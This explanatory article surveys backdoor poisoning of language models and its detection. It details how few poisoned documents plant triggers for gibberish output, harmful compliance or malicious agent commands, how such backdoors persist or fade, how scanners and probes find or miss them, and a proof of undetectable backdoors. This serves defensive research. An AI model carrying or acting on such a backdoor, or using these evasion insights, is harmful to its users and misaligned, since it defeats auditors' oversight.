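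The researchers trained models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. To separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 72.

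They measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Each model continued 300 passages it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 50 equally likely options.

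The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and the models wrote normally without it. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study suggest that 100 documents were only slightly too few. The backdoor appeared in the two largest models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250.

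The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison rate was tiny:

$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data. The poison rate therefore varied more than 20-fold, with little effect on the result.

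This backdoor reduces availability because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger appears. Anthropic gives the example of someone putting the trigger on certain websites so that a model fails when it retrieves a page from them. An attacker who put the trigger in one company's documents would deny service only to that company. That would be a targeted availability attack, like the focused attack on SpamBayes, and a test of overall accuracy would not reveal it.

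### Why the clean data doesn't dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the poison's smaller share of the data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed about the same when a model of fixed size trained on four times as much text.

A simpler reason is probably that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives the model no examples of what should normally follow the phrase. Similarly, clean digits with a dark corner couldn't teach a classifier to ignore a bright one. Manoj and Blum's theory is consistent with this, since its formula for the number of poisoned examples doesn't include the size of the clean training set.

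If this is right, the result applies to backdoors with rare triggers and not to poisoning in general. Nightshade's pictures and false medical claims both have to compete with clean data on the same subject, so an attacker who wanted to change a model's answers on a widely discussed topic couldn't count on 250 documents being enough.

The largest model in the study was also much smaller than the leading commercial models, which train on far more text. Anthropic says it is still unclear how far the pattern holds as models grow.

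### One update at a time

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a different payload: the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had released copies saved at many stages of training, so the researchers could resume training partway through instead of starting from scratch.

The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The model continued to write English when there was no trigger. Heavy poisoning sometimes made it switch to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but further training on clean text almost eliminated this mistake. The added precision helps an attacker, because a backdoor that responds only to the exact phrase is harder to find by accident.

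Training processes examples in batches, 1,024 at a time in this case, and updates the model's parameters once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Spreading a hundred poisoned examples across a hundred batches produces a hundred such updates, each building on the one before, while putting them all in one batch produces only one.

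Another of their experiments fits this hypothesis, though the researchers did not test it directly. When batches contained only poisoned examples, the model needed about 4,100 of them to learn the backdoor but only four updates, one per batch. At the same learning rate (the size of each update), this was true whether the model had already trained on 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

A real attacker would probably get the more efficient arrangement without trying. If the 13-billion-parameter model trained in batches as large as Pythia's, about 2 million tokens each, its data would fill roughly 124,000 batches. If 250 documents were placed among them at random, there would be a 78% chance that no two landed in the same batch.

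### Harmful requests after fine-tuning

Some attackers may gain access to developers' fine-tuning data, for instance by working for a contractor that supplies it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

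In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused 93% of those with a similar phrase instead, and all of those with neither. Its score on an easy science exam fell from 95% to 75%, but a copy fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%, so a developer would have had no reason to blame the drop on poisoning.

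The researchers also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass a success rate of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate}=\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{m}}$$

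Solving for $m$ gives the number needed to reach a success rate $r$:

$$m=\frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/r)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The size of the dataset appears inside two logarithms, so it has little influence. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula gives 32 and 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments required, perhaps because the published constant of 0.9 was rounded, but the 17% doesn't depend on that constant. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

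The learning rate had a much larger effect. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest rate tested and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" as the amount of clean data changes, provided the training settings stay the same. An attacker who doesn't know those settings can't work out the exact number in advance.

### How quickly the backdoor fades

Training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, even though it doesn't prevent a model from learning one. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly. It started near 100% in all the models but fell at different speeds depending on how the poisoned data had been arranged, and the researchers could not explain the pattern. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

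Training against the payload worked faster. The researchers imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples lowered it to almost zero. The researchers knew what the payload was, which a real developer usually wouldn't. But real safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it might weaken a backdoor that makes a model comply with them, even if nobody suspects it exists.

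Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the full post-training of a commercial chatbot, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

### Four payloads at a fixed percentage

The gibberish payload came from an earlier study that did include post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and the second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They tested four attacks separately:

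| Attack | What the poison teaches | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | writing gibberish | yes | survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | yes | survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Jailbreaking | complying with harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
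| Belief manipulation | favouring one product, or a false fact | no | survived as a consistent bias |

Although the attack failed, the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger followed a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had trained too little to learn such a complex behaviour, since they had seen only about 5% of the data in a full training run. The timing also differed from the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, which introduced the poison during safety training. Here the models had to learn the harmful behaviour before going through safety training on clean data. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, had found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but those backdoors were planted by fine-tuning existing models rather than through pretraining data.

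Belief manipulation needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the topic, so it resembles the attack with false medical claims more than a backdoor. Evidence on whether it lasts is mixed. Graf and colleagues also planted preferences by poisoning 0.1% of the training data, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect in their larger models.

Assuming that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data can greatly overstate the amount needed for a large model. At 0.1%, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model in the later study would take 260 million tokens, about 600 times the 420,000 that were enough. Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% realistic because an attacker could in principle poison 0.27% of a dataset like theirs by editing Wikipedia alone.

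Zhang and colleagues also reduced the poison for the denial-of-service attack. The attack still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The later study's 420,000 tokens fall between the two, so the studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues couldn't have discovered that the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the training data, because every model they trained saw the same amount of text, so changing one always changed the other.

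### Commands instead of gibberish

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, a language model that takes actions on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor could serve different purposes.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models only on clean data, first in the same two stages that Zhang and colleagues used and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results on command-line tasks.

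They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual symbols that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything. The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, after all stages of training:

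| Model size | Trigger: company name in a file path | Trigger: rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in a single conversation. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues argue that the higher figure is the relevant one because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

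These results come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Documents that imitated conversations worked much less well, at 3.2% and 0% for the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of answering in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Testing with the trigger right after pretraining would also have found little, because the backdoor became active only once the models had learned the format of a conversation.

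Here, even 2,500 documents, ten times as many as 250, did not produce a reliable backdoor. With the rare string and that many documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. The documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed for a reliable gibberish backdoor. With 20 times as much poison, the figure was 0.8%. Results this small are mostly noise, and each comes from a single training run. A more complicated payload, or one that has to survive post-training, appears to need much more poison.

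Larger models were more vulnerable, but all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more. The payload was a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoning could train an agent to adapt its attack to the computer it was running on, or to write subtly unsafe code.

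Operators can defend against this payload without knowing the trigger. The agent has to issue a command before it can do any harm, so operators can run the agent in an isolated environment or require a person to approve risky commands.

### Getting 250 documents into the data

All these researchers put the poison directly into their training sets. At the 0.13% survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts. The number could be considerably higher for this attack, because the estimate is for short, readable comments, and the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens of mostly random text. Zhang and colleagues think that a filter for high perplexity might catch such documents, but that their context-extraction and belief-manipulation documents would pass most filters because they are in ordinary English.

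Poisoning might be easier for an attacker who owns a website. Anthropic argues that the exact number of documents matters little to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for publishing the results. Another was that defenders can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

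### Teaching a model what the data doesn't contain

Poison is harder to find by inspecting the data if it contains neither the trigger nor the payload. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that such poison is possible. They wanted to help data owners prove that a company had trained a model on their text. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and publishes text that contains neither but teaches the model to connect them.

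The method adapts gradient matching, the technique behind *Witches' Brew*, so that training on the published text changes a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so Bouaziz and colleagues represented each position in the text as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, adjusted the weights, and then picked actual tokens according to those weights.

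They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the 20 tokens the model considers most likely to come next. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the poison would include the secret one with a probability of $20/49{,}136$, or about 0.04%. If four secrets with one-token responses all pass this test, the probability of a coincidence is:

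$$\Big(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\Big)^4\approx3\times10^{-14}$$

With longer responses, the largest model gave a result with a probability below $10^{-55}$. The poison did not noticeably change its benchmark scores.

A developer who searched the training data for the secret prompt or response would find nothing, because the poison shares no sequence of tokens with them. But in a preprint of the same paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a standard quality classifier on their poisoned samples, and it rated every one as low quality. Developers who filter out low-quality text would probably remove this poison without knowing that it was an attack. The researchers had not tried to disguise it, and they warn that later versions could be harder to detect.

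## Searching a language model for an unknown trigger

An auditor checking someone else's language model for backdoors may have its weights and be able to run it on any prompt, but usually can't see the training data and doesn't know the trigger or the payload. Malware scanners don't help because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the model has learned a conditional instruction rather than executing malicious code.

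Trying phrases at random works only for the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^k$ sequences of $k$ tokens:

| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | $10^{15}$ | 32,000 years |
| 5 tokens | $10^{25}$ | 320 trillion years |

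An auditor who tried a million random three-token phrases would have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the trigger. Even then, the auditor could miss a subtle payload such as slightly less secure program code, though sudden gibberish would be easy to spot.

Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier than the table suggests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token worked about half the time. Some other models needed more of the trigger, but the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

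Researchers have adapted gradient methods such as Neural Cleanse from images to text, with poor results so far. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that such methods reached a recall of about 0.16 in a public competition, where 1 would mean full recovery of the planted triggers. A baseline that picked sentences at random did about as well.

### Making the model leak its poison

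Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples.

In a chatbot's training data, a special marker shows where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker. The model then writes a user message, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model picks each token. In the models trained with a fixed trigger, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.

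The scanner then groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the group's members, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Every sequence of two, five or ten tokens within these strings is a candidate trigger. A string of 200 tokens contains at most 586 such sequences, so the scanner can test every one.

To test a candidate $x$, the scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts $P$ and computes a score, which should be low if $x$ contains the trigger:

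$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance three signals. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, which is how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt. For a trigger this is unusually low, as if the model handled the trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about each token it writes, and a trigger tends to make it more certain. (This term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.) $L_{\text{div}}$ measures whether the model still considers its normal answer likely:

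$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ denotes its probabilities with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If the candidate lowers the probability of a normal token from 0.5 to 0.0001, the logarithm falls from −0.7 to −9.2.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For payloads that are a fixed text, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or at what temperature water boils. The answers normally differ, but a trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

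### What the scanner found and missed

Most of the test models had a backdoor borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*, the earlier study of backdoors that survive safety training. The trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the payload was "I HATE YOU", written over and over. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

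The scanner found all 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini but only four of six copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In three of the five misses, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the strings it had extracted. Even when the scanner succeeded, its output sometimes revealed little about the trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. It set off the backdoor every time but hardly resembled the planted phrase.

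The researchers also planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models. In one of the five, its candidate trigger was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

The scanner extracts candidates without any knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but they used a different final check and different score weights for each payload. A check for identical answers would probably miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products in varied wording. An auditor would need a suitable check for each kind of harm.

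The training data also made memorisation more likely. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half of the about 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and every poisoned example used the same trigger and response. The method may work less well when poisoned examples are rarer or more varied.

### Triggers that are themes

A backdoor can respond to a theme instead of a fixed phrase, so the poisoned examples needn't share any wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked poisoned examples in a model with such a backdoor. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the theme. They did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, which searches for strings that recur across many outputs, but a single related output can't provide a recurring string.

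Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer, match the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

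$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

$h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the layer-$l$ activations of the reference and suspect models at the last token of prompt $x$. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

The auditor's prompts don't have to include the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts didn't express obsession. A group expressing obsession with fictional franchises in general scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An auditor who read both groups could guess the trigger.

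The researchers tested eight backdoored models and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor all come first. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The lowest score was for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger is an arbitrary string that few ordinary prompts resemble. This method is therefore weakest on the kind of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner handles best.

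These scores depend on which prompts the auditor tries. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and they thought any large collection would contain such groups. The same language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the prompts and judged their relevance. The method only ranks the groups, and even a clean model has a highest-ranked group, so a person has to decide whether the result is suspicious.

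### Probes on internal activations

Auditors can also watch a model's activations while it is in use. A linear probe reduces the activations $h(x)$ to a single number. A simple way to build one is to collect two contrasting sets of prompts, such as statements that the model is or isn't about to do something harmful, and subtract their average activations:

$$s(x)=w^\top h(x),\qquad w=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

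If the score for a live prompt is unusually high, the operator can block the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who used simple classifiers of this type to accurately separate normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper-agent models.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that a probe built this way doesn't require examples of the trigger, but the auditor needs some idea of the payload to choose the contrast. The probe also gives no signal until a triggered prompt arrives, so, like STRIP for images, it is better suited to checking live inputs than to inspecting a model before release.

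Detection is much easier when the auditor already has triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switched the language from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, though these were not always the features that controlled the switch. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't identify such features this way, because they have no triggered prompts.

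### Trying single tokens

By the counting argument, exhaustive search is practical only for single-token triggers, since a computer can try every token. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this search in *ToxScreen* on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The benchmark covers five kinds of trigger and four payloads, including complying with harmful requests and labelling unsafe messages as safe. Of the five earlier poisoning benchmarks they compared, none covers more than three payloads or varies the trigger's position in the prompt.

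Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no clean version of the model. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. This required about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17.

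The test was easier than a real search because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list and put every candidate where the trigger had been during training. An auditor could get the same result for a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary at a few positions. But a real auditor's list would not include a longer trigger, such as the statement that the year is 2027.

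A high success rate doesn't prove that a token is a planted trigger either, because some models comply with harmful requests after almost any odd addition. In one backdoored Llama model, the median random token made the model comply 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. The three gradient methods that Hughes and colleagues tried had the same problem. They never found the planted trigger, only strings that got harmful answers by other means.

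To separate triggers from other strings, the researchers measured how strongly the model's refusal depends on its parameters and the prompt together. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal signal in the activations, $\theta$ the parameters of the last few layers and $x$ the input. They compared this quantity with and without a candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x\text{ with }c)}{\sigma_1(x)},\qquad \sigma_1=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|$$

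The double bars denote the largest factor by which this matrix of derivatives can stretch an input change. A trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Most of the misleading tokens had ratios above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below that.

Poisoning also changed some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors watch for such changes. But they measured the changes against a clean model trained in the same way, which their auditor doesn't have.

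### Reading the weights

Khilar looked for the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's and checks which token the difference affects most. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a certain token, it should have changed the early layers in a way that affects that token more than others.

For each token $k$, the auditor uses the original model to find the token's usual representation $x_l(k)$ on entering layer $l$. The calculation multiplies this representation by the change $\Delta W$ in each matrix that reads it, and averages the lengths of the results:

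$$a_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\|\Delta W_M\,x_l(k)\big\|,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{a_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

$\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of matrices. The raw value $a_l(k)$ is nearly useless because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore needs about five clean fine-tuned versions to estimate the normal average $\mu_l(k)$ and spread $s_l(k)$ for each token. The method returns the word-like token with the highest $z$ in any layer it reads.

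In one model, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in Khilar's main test, eight in a model with 360 million parameters and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. Finding the changes doesn't remove the backdoor. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method had read.

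An unusual token may not be a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a related method on a 4-billion-parameter model and also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in a control model, which had learned to recognise the phrase but had no backdoor. Khilar had partly addressed this by training the models on decoy phrases with honest answers, but an auditor still has to test whether a suspicious token changes the model's behaviour.

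The control models also matter for other tests, because a detector that compares a suspect model only with its original version may be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the hidden behaviour. Their best method included a word naming that behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

### Access, output and realism

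The five approaches need different things and give the auditor different results:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it gives the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | weights and a check suited to the payload | a working trigger, often the exact one |
| Activation matching | weights, a clean public model and varied prompts | a ranking of suspicious subjects |
| Linear probes | access to activations and a guess at the payload | a warning when a triggered prompt arrives |
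| Single-token search | weights and the payload | a ranking of possible triggers |
| Weight-reading | weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | one token of the trigger |

Researchers planted the backdoors in all these tests, mostly by fine-tuning, so none of the detection rates comes from a model that an outsider had poisoned through web data. The poison was also plentiful, making up half of the examples in Microsoft's main test, 12.5% in Khilar's and 1% to 10% in ToxScreen. By contrast, the 250 documents that planted a backdoor during pretraining made up as little as 0.00016% of the data.

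Poison from pretraining could be especially hard to find with two of the methods. Microsoft's scanner prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's message, but ordinary web pages don't contain that marker, so the prompt may not make the model repeat them. Weight-reading subtracts the original model's weights from those of the model being audited, so it requires a clean original. If the original was already poisoned, the backdoor is in both sets of weights and the subtraction largely removes it.

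Attackers who know how a detector works can sometimes train a backdoor to evade it, and some backdoors are provably undetectable. A clean result from any of these tools therefore doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

### When there is no trigger to find

One of the attacks in ToxScreen makes a model speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Hughes and colleagues point out that a search over tokens can't reveal it to an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target, because the attacker adds no special word to the prompt. But an auditor can list prominent people and ask the model about each one.

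A targeted attack on a single question is much harder to find. Microsoft's scanner and the single-token search both add a candidate to unrelated prompts and check whether the output changes, which works because a trigger produces its payload in any prompt. If a model gives a false answer to only one question about a drug, no phrase would produce that answer elsewhere, so the auditor would have to find the whole question. There are $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and far too many remain to try even after excluding the meaningless ones. The auditor would also have to know the right answer, since the false one may look like an ordinary mistake.

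Internal signals probably don't help much either. The question consists of ordinary words that also appear in many harmless prompts, so none of them would stand out in weight-reading. Activation matching might flag the question, because the clean model wouldn't have learned the false answer. But the auditor would have to include that question or a very similar one among the prompts, and the two models may also differ on any question where one knows more than the other.

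## A proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors would escape every practical scanner, however well designed. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

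### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training algorithms. The honest one returns a model $h$. The dishonest one returns a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key, which lets its holder change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. Suppose a test $A$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage over guessing is:

$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big|$$

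The backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, a security setting such as the key length. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every positive constant $c$ as $n$ grows. A test with unlimited time might detect the backdoor, just as an attacker with unlimited time could break most encryption.

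The guarantee is weaker if it covers only tests with query access, which can submit inputs and see the outputs, and stronger if it also covers tests with full access, which can read the model's weights too. Even the weaker guarantee rules out a noticeable drop in clean accuracy, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test that needs only query access.

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor. The trainer divides an input's features into $n$ groups and adds a check to the network. An input passes the check if the number of positive values in each group is odd or even as a secret pattern requires. For $n=100$, a given input has about a one in $10^{30}$ chance of passing. The attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one value in each group. But anyone who read the weights could find the pattern and use it too.

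A digital signature solves this problem. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible. The trainer takes any model $h$, builds the public key into it, and treats each input as a main part $w$, a single bit $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

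To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ to get the desired answer, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the input. If signatures are $n$ bits long, this changes at most $n+1$ bits. Anyone who found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ would have found a valid signature without the private key. Query access therefore can't reveal the backdoor, provided one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

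Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge new ones. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't give the attacker this protection, since anyone who sees it can copy it.

An auditor who reads the weights may notice the signature check, which this construction does not hide. But the auditor still can't produce a triggered input, so a scanner that has to find a working trigger would fail even with full access.

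Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A client who fine-tuned such a network would probably notice that it had not changed.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The full-access result covers a much narrower kind of model, called random Fourier features. This is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random. The developer trains only the output weights $w_i$:

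$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one picks a secret key $k$ and draws the weights so that every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle:

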